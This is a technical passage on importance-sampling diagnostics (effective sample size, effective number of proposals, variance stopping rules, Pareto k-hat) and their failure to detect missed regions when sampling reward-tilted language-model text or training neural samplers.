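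In the limit of many draws, the variants differ on this example. The perplexity fraction tends to exp(−KL(σ‖q)), about 0.02, and the fraction based on one over the largest weight tends to 0.0002. But every variant gives a fraction of 1 for a sample of 1,000 draws with none from family B. Martino and Elvira note that equal weights can arise in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when every draw lies in a flat tail of the target.

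Normalisation also discards the mean weight. A user who doesn't know Z can't tell that a single mean is low, but a later proposal that reaches B would produce a higher one. Elvira and colleagues propose comparing successive proposals this way, using their unnormalised weights.

### The effective number of proposals

A different remedy is to look at the draws as well as their weights. Mousavi and Elvira (2026) do this in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* for samplers that use several proposals at once. Their effective number of proposals (ENP) estimates how many of the proposals contribute something distinct. For a language model, the proposals might be several prompts, each meant to elicit a different kind of answer.

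The calculation needs a similarity score between every two draws, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Let vₙ be the share of the total weight that belongs to draws from proposal n. For each of these draws, add up the weight of all draws in the sample, each multiplied by its similarity to the draw in question, and divide by the same sum restricted to proposal n. The ratio is 1 if only proposal n produces draws of that kind, and larger if others do too. The redundancy ρₙ is the weighted average of these ratios, capped at 1/vₙ, and

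ENP = 1 / Σ vₙ²·ρₙ.

Two equally weighted proposals that produce unrelated draws have vₙ = 1/2 and ρₙ = 1, so the ENP is 2. If both produce the same kind of draw, ρₙ is 2 and the ENP is 1.

Mousavi and Elvira tested the measure on a two-dimensional target with five separate peaks, taking 500 draws from each proposal. With five proposals on five different peaks, the ESS fraction was 0.794 and the ENP was 5.0. With all five on the same peak, the ESS fraction fell only slightly, to 0.733, but the ENP fell to 1.0. Six proposals in two groups of three gave an ESS fraction of 0.790 and an ENP of 2.0.

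The measure thus detects proposals that have collapsed onto the same region. It doesn't account for regions that no proposal reaches, so an ENP of 1 is possible whether the target has one peak or five. With a single proposal, the most common arrangement for text, the ENP is always 1 and therefore uninformative. A high value doesn't prove coverage either. In an adaptive run with 50 proposals that all started on one peak, the standard algorithm ended with an average ENP of 4.47 but had reached only 3.60 of the five peaks.

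The ENP was more useful as a signal for moving proposals. When it fell below 2.5, Mousavi and Elvira moved 40% of them, either to random points in the search area or near high-weight draws. Coverage rose to 4.90 peaks, and the mean squared error fell from 46.5 to 2.9. Moving proposals whenever the ESS fraction fell below 0.5 reached 4.75 peaks with an error of 13.5, and it required 22 interventions per run instead of about one. The search area was a known square, where random points soon land near every peak. For text, which has no comparable search area, the user would have to write prompts that lead to new kinds of answer and choose a similarity score that treats a coordinate proof and a classical proof as different, but two paraphrases of either as the same.

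## A variance test that passes whether or not the estimate has converged

A common stopping rule is to estimate the variance of the weighted average and stop drawing once the estimate is small. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves one theorem about how many draws are needed and another about why this rule doesn't show whether the user has taken that many.

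### How many draws are enough

Let ρ(x) = σ(x)/q(x), the weight w(x) divided by Z. Since ρ averages 1 over proposal draws, the distance of its sample mean from 1 is the relative error in the estimate of Z. Let L = KL(σ‖q), the average of log ρ over target draws. By the first theorem, about exp(L) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that log ρ is close to L for most target draws.

In the sufficient direction, take N = exp(L + t) draws with t ≥ 0. When Z is known, the expected absolute error of the weighted average of f is at most

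‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2·√P_σ(log ρ > L + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f under the target and P_σ is the probability for a target draw. In the necessary direction, take N = exp(L − t). For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate of Z reaches even (1 − δ)Z is at most

e^(−t/2) + P_σ(log ρ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The proof of sufficiency discards every draw with ρ above exp(L + t/2). These texts hold little of the target's probability, so discarding them barely changes the estimate, and the remaining weights are small enough for an ordinary variance calculation. The proof of necessity uses the proposal average of ρ, which is 1, so a draw from the proposal has ρ above a with probability at most 1/a. With a = exp(L − t/2), a sample of exp(L − t) draws contains a text with ρ above a with probability at most e^(−t/2). Nearly all of the target's probability lies in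 such texts, so without them the estimate of Z is far too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove similar bounds for the self-normalised estimate.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, reach the same exponential rate for rare events in long sums, in work that goes back to Choi's 2014 dissertation. They also describe how an undersized sample estimates the probability of only the part of the event that the sampler can reach with that many draws.

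A variance criterion requires more draws. The relative variance of the estimate of Z is χ²(σ‖q)/N, so keeping it fixed requires N to grow in proportion to χ². Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two requirements for binomial distributions. If the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, then L is 8.2 nats and exp(L) is about 3,700, while 1 + χ² is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. Under the target, log ρ has a standard deviation of 3.9, so the theorem determines the required number of draws only loosely. One standard deviation above L corresponds to about 180,000 draws. L grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows only as the square root of that number, so the threshold becomes sharper on a logarithmic scale as tosses are added.

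The critical sample size is as sharp as possible under a hard constraint. If the base model is the proposal and satisfies the constraint with probability P, every target text has ρ = 1/P, so log ρ doesn't vary. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the critical sample size in this case is 1/P, the expected number of draws until the first success. The variance criterion gives the same scaling, so by either calculation a grammar constraint that the base model meets once in 1,000 texts needs some multiple of 1,000 draws.

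### Gaussian rewards

When the rewards are Gaussian and the proposal is the base model, L equals β²s²/2, the quantity in the earlier table. Under the target, log ρ is also Gaussian, with mean L and standard deviation βs.

At βs = 3, L is 4.5 nats and exp(L) is 90, while the variance implies 8,100 draws per effective sample. For each sample size N, the last column of the table gives the probability under the target that a text scores below the level exceeded by one in N base-model draws. This is roughly the share of Z that a typical run recovers.

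| Draws | log N | Share of the target within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | L | 24% |
| 1,800 | L + 1 standard deviation | 60% |
| 8,100 | L + 1.5 standard deviations | 75% |
| 36,000 | L + 2 standard deviations | 85% |
| 730,000 | L + 3 standard deviations | 95% |

Nothing abrupt happens at 90 draws. The explicit error bounds are also too loose to save a user much work. Li and colleagues drop the square root from the first bound when estimating Z, but the bound still requires about 13 million draws for an expected error of 10%, while the variance formula guarantees the same accuracy with 810,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to get optimal bounds.

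Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives lower limits on the number of draws by another route. The normalised weights of N draws can differ from equal weights by at most log N in KL divergence and N − 1 in chi-squared divergence. If the target differs from the proposal by more than these amounts, N draws can't represent the difference. At βs = 3, with error allowances of 0.1, his theorem requires about 50 draws using KL divergence and about 6,700 using chi-squared. With fewer, there is at least an even chance that the sample overestimates Z by more than 10% or misjudges a particular average by more than 0.1. That average is the mean under the target of log ρ for the KL limit and of ρ itself for the chi-squared limit. The mean of ρ depends far more on the largest weights.

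### When the log weight is not concentrated

In the two-family example, where the proposal enters family B once in 10,000 draws although B holds half of the target, L is 3.9 nats and exp(L) is 50. Fifty draws have a 99.5% chance of missing B. The theorem still holds, but its condition isn't met here because no text has log ρ anywhere near 3.9. Its value is −0.7 throughout A and 8.5 throughout B, which gives a standard deviation of 4.6. Going one standard deviation above L gives 5,000 draws, which still miss B 61% of the time. It takes about 30,000 draws to see B at least once with 95% probability. In the theorem's error term, P_σ(log ρ > L + t/2) stays at one half until N reaches 500,000, when it drops to zero and the bound becomes 0.1.

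The discrepancy grows as B becomes rarer under q. If B still has half of the target's probability, exp(L) is about 0.5/√q(B), but seeing B takes on the order of 1/q(B) draws. For q(B) = 10⁻⁸, exp(L) is about 5,000 and the number of draws needed is on the order of 100 million.

Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem that does better here, for estimating the probability of a region to a given relative accuracy. It replaces σ in the KL divergence with σ restricted to the region. For B, the divergence is log(1/q(B)), so the critical size is 10,000 draws. The threshold is sharp because ρ is constant within B. The user must know about B to apply the theorem.

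In November 2026, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found a condition that needs no concentration. They consider a sequence of problems in which the target, the proposal and N may all change, and they ask when the estimate divided by the true value converges to 1. For the estimate of Z, the answer is: if and only if ρ(Y)/N converges to zero in probability, where Y is a draw from the target. (They work with continuous variables, but the proof uses only the ratio of the two distributions and carries over to texts.)

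The reason lies in the texts with ρ above cN, for some fixed c. On average they contribute P_σ(ρ > cN) to the estimate of Z/Z = 1. But a single such draw moves the estimate by more than c, so this contribution comes as jumps in occasional runs and is absent from the others. If P_σ(ρ > cN) goes to zero for every c, the jumps stop mattering and the contributions of the remaining texts average out.

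For two families, half of the target draws have ρ = 0.5/q(B), so N must grow faster than 1/q(B). For Gaussian rewards with growing βs, log N must exceed L by a number of standard deviations that grows without limit. At one standard deviation, for example, 16% of the target draws have ρ far above N. Beh and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges whenever log N grows faster than L, without further assumptions. All these conditions involve the target, so a user who has only proposal draws can't verify them.

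### The estimated variance

That leaves the variance estimated from the sample. For the weighted average of f with Z known, it is

v_N = (1/N²)·Σ f(xᵢ)²·ρ(xᵢ)² − (estimate)²/N.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and stops when v_N falls below it. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any target, any proposal and any f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, there is a sample size

N ≤ ε^(−2) · 2^(1 + ε^(−3))

at which v_N is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The limit contains nothing about the target or the proposal. Accurate estimation can take arbitrarily many draws, but the test is likely to pass by a point that depends on the tolerance alone.

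Chatterjee and Diaconis's proof chooses N to suit the pair of distributions, and only the upper limit on N is universal, although their wording suggests one N for all problems. No fixed N above 1 would work for small ε, because if ρ equals N with probability 1/N and is otherwise almost zero, most runs contain at least one large value and v_N is about 1 or more. The statement is trivially true at N = 1, since a single draw has no spread, but the proof supplies an N above 1/ε². The upper limit is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether it can be lowered to something reasonable. They call the theorem a conceptual proof that the test is flawed.

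The test can pass before the estimate has converged because the weights ρ can't be heavy at every scale. Since ρ averages 1 under the proposal, its tail probabilities P_q(ρ ≥ t), integrated over all t, come to 1. If the values of t are divided into the intervals 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, at least one of the first 1/ε³ or so intervals must contribute no more than ε³ to the total. That interval contains a value t that ρ exceeds unusually rarely. In a sample of N draws, with N about t/ε², there is a probability of at least 1 − 3ε that no draw has ρ above ε²N. When none does, v_N is at most ε² times the sample average of f²ρ, whose expected value is at most 1, so v_N exceeds ε with probability at most ε. At this sample size v_N is therefore likely to be small, regardless of how ρ is distributed at larger values.

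The two-family example has a single gap, from 0.5 to 5,000, and v_N for the estimate of Z is exactly zero in every run that misses B. Choi and Glynn describe the same pattern for a random walk that can exit on either of two sides when the sampler favours one of them. Accuracy improves with more draws until the neglected side becomes the main source of error, and improves again only when the draws begin to reach that side. They warn that a stopping rule based on the sample relative variance can end the run too early, because the variance may be temporarily small. *Annealed Importance Sampling* (1998) had already cautioned that the sample variance of the weights can be small even when the estimates are "wildly inaccurate".

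Even without a gap, v_N can mislead. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis tracked v_N up to a million draws, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout while the actual error did not. The arithmetic for 1,000 draws shows how this happens. About 41% of such runs contain no count above 65 heads. In these runs, the estimate of Z averages 16% of the true value and the estimated standard error is around 6% of the true value, so the estimate is about 14 standard errors too low.

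The ESS would have been about 7 there, low enough to reveal the problem. For f = 1, dividing v_N by the squared estimate gives exactly 1/ESS − 1/N. This division matters when the estimate is far too low, because a small variance may still be large relative to a small mean. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they have no proof that self-normalised statistics fail in the same way as v_N. For ESS, a limit depending only on the tolerance can't hold, except in the trivial case N = 1, because if βs grows while N stays fixed, the heaviest draw takes nearly all the weight and the ESS approaches 1. The ESS therefore detects broad Gaussian mismatches that v_N misses, though not a missing family.

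A much larger sample may not fix the problem. In the 2016 paper, Sanz-Alonso estimated chi-squared divergences by simulation with 100 million draws. His table lists a necessary sample size of about 10,000 for a Gaussian target shifted by 3.5 standard deviations, but the exact formula that Sanz-Alonso and Wang later gave implies 173,000. Sampling from the proposal would produce a shortfall of about this size, because most of the variance comes from values that rarely appear even in 100 million draws.

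Estimating L instead does not help, as Chatterjee and Diaconis suspected. The usual estimate, log N minus the entropy of the normalised weights, can never exceed log N, so N is always at least the exponential of the estimated KL and the test always passes. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the estimate's average exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2 at any sample size. No comparable bound limits underestimation. With 1,000 draws from the two-family proposal, the estimate averages 0.57 nats, while the true value is 3.9. The paper uses the estimate for a purpose that underestimation doesn't harm. When N texts are drawn from the base model and one is returned with probability proportional to its weight, the average estimate is an upper bound on how far the returned text's distribution lies from the base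 model, and that distribution is itself limited by what N draws are likely to contain.

### The expected share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis wanted a diagnostic that is not itself an importance sampling estimate. They propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights, which gives the reciprocal of the ∞-ESS, and averaging this ratio over many independent runs of N draws. Z cancels, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1, so its average is easy to estimate to a fixed absolute accuracy. The user accepts N when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

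They prove in full generality that a small average share is necessary. If e is the expected relative error of the estimate of Z, the average share is at most

C · max(1/N, log log(1/e) / log(1/e)),

with C an unspecified constant. This is far too weak for practical use. Even if C were 1, an error of 0.01% would limit the share only to 0.24.

It matters more to a user whether a small share is sufficient for convergence, and here they offer mainly a heuristic. Suppose N is below exp(L), and let a be the value that ρ exceeds about once in N draws, so that the largest ρ in the sample is near a. The other values sum to about N·P_σ(ρ ≤ a). If the target's probability below a is concentrated just below a, this sum is of the same order as a, and the largest weight keeps a substantial share. The share then becomes small only after N passes exp(L).

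They prove this for exponentially tilted distributions in growing systems, which have the same form as reward-tilted text. The proof requires that no first-order phase transition lie between the proposal's tilt strength and the target's. At such a transition, the typical reward jumps as the tilt increases, when a rare family with a very high reward overtakes the common one. The condition therefore excludes the case in which a user would most need the diagnostic. Beyond this setting, they expect the diagnostic to work in "many natural examples". In the coin example, averages over 500 runs were stable and correctly indicated that the estimate had not converged. In Donald Knuth's problem of counting self-avoiding paths on a 10 × 10 grid, using random paths, the average share was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000.

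They also give a counterexample. The proposal is uniform on the points 1 to M, and the target gives the last point slightly more than half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly. With M = 10,000, ρ is about 5,000 at the last point and 0.5 at every other point, so this is essentially the two-family example.

The average share still works at this degree of rarity. With 1,000 draws, the share is 0.001 in 90.5% of runs and about 0.91 in most of the others, so the average is 0.085, well above the threshold of 0.01. The average stays above about 0.02 until N is large, and it drops below the threshold only at around 500,000 draws, when the estimated share of B is typically within 4 percentage points of the truth. But the user has to estimate the average from repeated runs, which help only because they add more draws. Thirty runs of 1,000 draws have a 95% chance of including a text from B,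 the same as one run of 30,000.

With q(B) = 10⁻⁸ and the weight of e²⁰ from the earlier example of a rare, highly rewarded region, the diagnostic wrongly indicates convergence even if the user knows the average exactly. At 10,000 draws per run, the runs without B contribute 0.0001 to the average. The runs with B have a share close to 1, but only one run in 10,000 includes B, so they add another 0.0001. The total, 0.0002, is far below the threshold of 0.01, and it stays below that threshold for every N from just over 100 to about a million. If the user estimates the average from 500 runs of 10,000 draws, there is a 95% chance that none of the five million draws lands in B, which would make the estimate even lower.

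## The Pareto k diagnostic for heavy-tailed weights

The single largest weight varies a great deal from run to run, so Pareto k uses dozens or hundreds of the largest weights and measures how quickly they thin out towards the top. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (latest version 2024) describes a method that computes k and also replaces the most extreme weights with steadier ones. Statisticians mainly use the method to check Bayesian models, and the R package built on it has been downloaded more than three million times.

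### Fitting and smoothing the tail

For most textbook distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(w > u + y, given w > u) = (1 + k·y/τ)^(−1/k).

Here τ sets the scale and k sets the shape. A positive k gives a power-law tail, k = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative k gives a tail that stops at u + τ/|k|. The procedure has four steps.

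1. Sort the N weights and take the M largest, where M is the smaller of N/5 and 3√N, rounded down. This gives 94 weights for 1,000 draws and 300 for 10,000. The next weight below them serves as u.
2. Fit the distribution to these M weights. The fitted shape is k-hat.
3. Replace the M weights, in order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. With 1,000 draws, the largest weight becomes the 99.5th percentile of the fitted tail. No new weight may exceed the largest original one.
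4. Compute the weighted averages from the new weights, and warn the user if k-hat is too high.

Smoothing reduces variance but adds some bias. Because of the cap in step 3, it can't make up for high-weight texts that the sampler never drew.

### The thresholds

When k is positive, the weights have finite moments only of orders below 1/k. Below k = 1/3 the third moment exists, so by the Berry–Esseen theorem the error of an average approaches a normal distribution quickly. In simulations, importance sampling was very stable in this range. Below k = 1/2 the variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies. Between 1/2 and 1 the raw weights have a mean but no finite variance. The smoothed estimate still has a finite variance, but its error shrinks only as N^(k−1). At k = 0.7, halving the error therefore takes ten times as many draws, rather than the usual four times as many.

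The 0.7 threshold comes from simulations and a rule of thumb, not from a moment becoming infinite at that value. Under the rule, weights with an exact Pareto tail need 10^(1/(1−k)) draws for an error of about 10%. That is 100 draws at k = 1/2, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Above 0.7, bias also outweighs variance, so the estimated standard error becomes too small.

The latest version of the paper inverts the rule to get a threshold that depends on sample size, 1 − 1/log₁₀ N. This threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. The recommended warning level is the lower of this value and 0.7, so 0.7 applies above about 2,200 draws.

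### What k means for a tilted reward

With the base model as proposal, the weight is exp(β r), and k follows from how fast high rewards become rare. Suppose that P(r > t) falls as C·exp(−λt) for large t. Then

P(w > y) = P(r > log(y)/β) ≈ C·y^(−λ/β).

A generalised Pareto tail with positive k falls as y^(−1/k), so

k = β/λ.

If each additional point of reward makes texts ten times rarer, then λ = log 10 ≈ 2.3, and k reaches 0.7 at β = 1.6. The table also gives the limit of the ESS fraction for a purely exponential reward, which is (1 − 2k)/(1 − k)² for k < 1/2 and zero for k ≥ 1/2.

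| k = β/λ | Finite moments of the weights | Limit of ESS/N | Draws for an error of about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | orders below 3 | 0.75 | 32 |
| 1/2 | orders below 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | orders below 1.43 | 0 | 2,200 |
| 0.9 | orders below 1.11 | 0 | 10 billion |

The limiting ESS fraction is zero for both of the last two rows, although smoothing copes with one of them and not with the other. This is the main thing that k adds to ESS. (If β exceeds λ, Z is infinite. Texts of limited length always have a finite Z, but the target then sits near the top of the reward range, where draws are rarest.)

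The first example in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* is a tilt of this kind, though the paper doesn't describe it as one. The target is an exponential distribution with rate 1, and the proposals are exponentials with rates θ between 1.3 and 10. If the sampled value is the reward, then λ = θ and β = θ − 1, so k = 1 − 1/θ. The variance of the weights is infinite for θ above 2, consistent with the formula, and smoothing gave a lower error than raw weights for every θ.

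A user can also estimate k from the formula before choosing a tilt. In an exponential tail, rewards above a threshold exceed it by 1/λ on average, so k is β times this average excess. If the top 94 of 1,000 base-model rewards exceed the 95th highest by 0.4 points on average, the estimated k would reach 0.7 at β = 1.75. This calculation is the Hill estimator, an older estimate of the tail shape. With a prompted or fine-tuned proposal, the weight also contains p0(x)/q(x), so k no longer depends only on the tail of the reward.

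For Gaussian rewards, k is 0 in the limit, because the upper tail thins faster than any exponential and all moments of the weights are finite. In practice, Gaussian rewards behave much like rewards with exponential tails, because over the range that a sample covers, the tail resembles an exponential whose rate rises only slowly as more draws reach higher rewards. The approximate values of k-hat below come from fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to the exact quantiles of a Gaussian tail. The errors are root-mean-square relative errors in the unsmoothed estimate of Z, and s is the standard deviation of the reward.

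| Draws | 1 − 1/log₁₀ N | k-hat at βs = 2 | Error at βs = 2 | k-hat at βs = 3 | Error at βs = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 23% | 1.05 | 285% |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 7% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.75 | 9% |

K-hat works well as a diagnostic here, even though it is a poor estimate of the true k. At βs = 3, it stays far too high until the error is nearly acceptable. The doubtful entry is βs = 2 with 1,000 draws, where k-hat is just below the threshold but the error is 23%. A fitted k has a standard error of roughly (1 + k)/√M, about 0.17 in this case, so many runs would produce a warning and others would not.

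A bounded reward gives bounded weights, so the true k can't be positive, but the bound may lie far above any weight in the sample. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* tested this with 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed Student-t proposal for a normal target. The ratios are bounded in every dimension, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷. As the dimension grew, k-hat rose past 0.7 and then past 1, and by 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight. Here too k-hat described the sampled part of the tail, which determines the error at that sample size as long as the draws reach all the important regions. The fit makes little sense for a checker that returns 0 or 1, because the weights take only two values. If more than 94 of 1,000 answers pass, the 94 largest weights all equal the threshold.

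### A family that the sample missed

In the two-family example, 1,000 draws usually miss family B, which holds half of the target probability. When they do, the 94 weights used in the fit are all equal and none exceeds the threshold, so there is no tail to fit. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) treats a very similar case as k = 0. Its target has two separate peaks with 80% and 20% of the probability, and the proposal matches one of them exactly. The paper calls k-hat a local diagnostic for this reason.

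One remedy they suggest is to estimate the forward KL from the same smoothed weights, but when Z is unknown, the constant weights in their example give an estimate of zero. They also suggest starting the fitting procedure from several widely scattered points, which is more likely to work because it can produce draws from the second peak.

Exactly equal weights are unrealistic, so suppose that the log weights also vary within each family, following a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Without any texts from B, k-hat is about 0.25, well within the range described as very stable. A single text from B typically raises it to about 0.7, barely above the threshold of 0.67. The same text typically cuts the ESS from about 370 to between 1 and 2. ESS reacts more strongly because it squares the weights, while an outlier affects the Pareto fit roughly through its logarithm. A user who computes only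 k-hat could therefore overlook the one draw that reveals the problem.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* notes that one can construct cases in which a thick tail looks thin, and cites the discrete counterexample of Chatterjee and Diaconis. It reports no such cases in its simulations and applications, except with very few draws, but this experience comes largely from problems where the proposal and target overlap well. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the method's main use, the proposal is a model fitted to all the data and the target is the same model without one observation, so the two usually cover the same regions. A base model and a strongly tilted target may not overlap this well. The paper also points out that k-hat is not itself an importance sampling estimate, a property Chatterjee and Diaconis wanted in a diagnostic, but k-hat is still computed from the same draws.

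Small particle counts add a difficulty of their own. With 32 particles, the fit rests on six weights. To steady such fits, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* shrinks the estimate towards 0.5, as if ten more observations had pointed there:

reported k-hat = (M × fitted k + 5)/(M + 10).

For M = 6, the ten imaginary observations outweigh the six real ones. A fitted k of 0 becomes 0.31, and the threshold for 32 draws is 0.34, so any fitted value above 0.06 triggers the warning. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the fitted value would have to be above 1.03. The result therefore depends mostly on which threshold the user applies. With four particles, M is zero and no fit is possible. In SMC, the shared ancestry of resampled particles makes the six weights even less informative.

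### Experience with Bayesian models

Yao and colleagues studied k-hat as a check on variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one by minimising the reverse KL, as KL-penalised training does. In a linear regression with 100 predictors, k-hat was 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the software's default rule. The higher value showed that the default rule had stopped the fit too early. In a series of logistic regressions, prediction errors jumped at a k-hat of about 0.7.

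They also report a case in which k-hat flagged a fit that had missed a peak. In a cancer classification model with 7,129 features, the fitted distribution left out one of two peaks in a parameter, and k-hat was 9.8. The draws came only from the other peak, but k-hat was high because the fit was also bad in the regions it sampled. Yao and colleagues expect this to be typical, since missing a peak in one parameter usually disturbs the joint distribution of all of them. Whether this holds for text depends on the sampler. If a proposal reproduces coordinate proofs faithfully but hardly ever writes a classical one, the coordinate proofs it draws give no sign that classical proofs are underrepresented.

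*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that k-hat and ESS measure different things. It computed both from 500 million draws per task. On tasks with little data, its four proposals all had average ESS fractions of about 0.47, yet k-hat exceeded 0.7 on 25% to 50% of the tasks. On tasks with plentiful data, one proposal had a lower average ESS fraction, 0.40, but an average k-hat of −0.35, which indicates a bounded tail. The first result needs careful interpretation because an average of 0.47 could combine tasks with excellent and terrible weights.

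*Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) examines a system in which a language model writes several candidate statistical programs, and an estimate of how well each explains the data determines its influence on the answer. The importance weights here belong to draws of a statistical model's hidden variables, not to texts. Programs can express the same model in different coordinates. For a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools, the centred version had a k-hat of 0.90 and an ESS fraction of at most 0.00012, while the other version had a k-hat of 0.64 and an ESS fraction between 0.03 and 0.07. With 64 groups instead of eight, the centred version's k-hat rose to 1.02.

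The weighted estimates were unreliable, as the high k values had indicated. Averaging 2,000 weights instead of using one reduced the discrepancy between the two versions by only 56%, and the centred version still received less than half the influence of the other. Yao and colleagues got similar k values, 1.00 and 0.64, for the same two versions eight years earlier.

### Pareto smoothing inside SMC

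SMC needs a rule for when to resample, and k-hat is an obvious candidate. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, tested this on samplers that move through a series of intermediate targets and use Metropolis-type moves to restore variety after resampling. They found little benefit. One reason is that k-hat reaches 0.7 only when the ESS is already small. One of their problems shifts a Gaussian by ten standard deviations, which gives weights of the same form as a Gaussian reward with βs = 10. Keeping the ESS at 90% of N, a common choice, divides this shift into about 31 steps. With 1,000 particles, waiting for k-hat to reach 0.7 would divide it into about five, each with a limiting ESS fraction of around 2%.

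When Tan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter distribution to exchange-rate data, resampling only when k-hat exceeded 0.7 cut the number of resampling steps from 115 to fewer than 4 and the running time from 58 seconds to 14.5. But the steps were too large, and the errors in the four parameters became 7 to 22 times larger. Smoothing the weights at each step lowered the errors by only 6% to 15%. Smoothing repeatedly without resampling or moving the particles was worse, because the bias accumulated. If these results transfer to particle filters over text, shortening the steps or adding particles would work better than smoothing the weights. The comparison is indirect, however, because most such filters lack the random moves.

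### Tail fits on language-model scores

No published study appears to report k-hat for a sampler of reward-tilted text. The nearest evidence on how generalised Pareto fits behave with language-model data comes from Zhou, who fitted them to toxicity scores of text from four models and set up checks against false findings.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 scores lay above the threshold. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A k-hat from 1,000 weighted texts is estimated from 94 weights, so it is about as noisy as the pilot estimate. By Zhou's sample-size formula, distinguishing a k of 0.65 from a k of 0.75 with 80% power requires about 4,500 tail values in each sample. Under the 3√N rule, that means 2.3 million draws per sample.

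The choice of threshold caused another false finding. Two of the models appeared to differ by 0.14 in tail shape when Zhou used the top 3% of scores, but not at any of the four other thresholds. The fixed formula for M removes the temptation to search for a convenient threshold, but the result may still depend on the threshold it sets. Refitting with half as many weights and with twice as many would show how much.

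Scores with an upper limit also caused problems. The toxicity classifier returns a probability, and many toxic texts scored just below 1. For the same model, the fitted shape ranged from −1 to 1.2 depending on the threshold. Zhou obtained consistent fits, with shapes between −0.18 and 0, by converting the probabilities to log-odds. This conversion can't be used for importance weights, because the estimates are sums of the weights themselves. For a different score, based on each text's improbability under a judge model, the generalised Pareto distribution fitted none of the models at any threshold tested.

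These shapes describe the scores, and exponentiating a score changes its tail. A reward with an exponential tail has shape 0, but its weights have k = β/λ, which may be large. Light-tailed rewards can therefore produce heavy-tailed weights.

Related work on language models has come close to the missing measurement. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the generalised Pareto tail of importance ratios to judge their reliability during reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates, from base-model samples alone, how much reward a tilted model can gain for a given KL divergence. It checks convergence by increasing the sample size. At strong tilts, the estimates are too low with 10 or 100 samples per prompt and settle at around 1,000 samples. K-hat would be easiest to compute in this setting, and it would show whether the tail of the sampled weights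 was still too heavy at 1,000 samples. But that many samples would almost certainly miss a family of high-reward responses with a base probability of 10⁻⁸, so neither the reward estimates nor k-hat would reflect it.

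## Neural samplers that score well and miss most of the target

Physicists and chemists face a sampling problem with the same structure as reward-tilted text. They can compute the energy E(x) of any arrangement x of atoms or field values, and they want draws from the distribution proportional to exp(−E(x)), whose normalising constant Z they don't know. Many now train a neural network to produce the draws. A common choice is a normalizing flow, which turns Gaussian noise into samples through invertible steps, so they can compute each sample's density q(x). The importance weight is then exp(−E(x))/q(x), and they monitor the ESS of these weights as they would for text. The variables are continuous, unlike text tokens, but some test problems have exactly known answers, so one can measure how much of the target a sampler with good weights has missed.

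In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu used a target made of eight well-separated Gaussian components in 16 dimensions. The control was a sampler that reproduces one component exactly and never draws from the other seven. That component holds 12.9% of the target, so the sampler misses 87.1%, yet its ESS fraction was 0.979, 0.987 and 0.996 in different runs. The more worrying result came from flows that Xu trained by minimising the reverse KL, which were not designed to fail. They reached two of the eight components and missed between 78% and 87% of the target, with ESS fractions of 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965.

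### Why a restricted sampler gets a perfect score

Let S be a set of regions with total target probability ω. Suppose that the sampler reproduces the target inside S and never leaves it, so that q(x) = σ(x)/ω in S and zero elsewhere. Every draw then has the weight

w(x) = Z·σ(x)/q(x) = Z·ω.

The weights are all equal, so the ESS fraction is 1 at every sample size. Yet the sampler misses a fraction 1 − ω of the target, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. The argument also applies to discrete variables. For example, a language model that could write only coordinate proofs, and matched the target distribution restricted to those proofs, would also have an ESS fraction of 1.

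In the earlier two-family example, the proposal entered family B once in 10,000 draws, and its ESS fraction had a limit of 0.0004. If the proposal enters B with frequency ε, the limit is about 4ε. This limit falls towards zero as ε shrinks, but jumps to 1 when ε is exactly zero.

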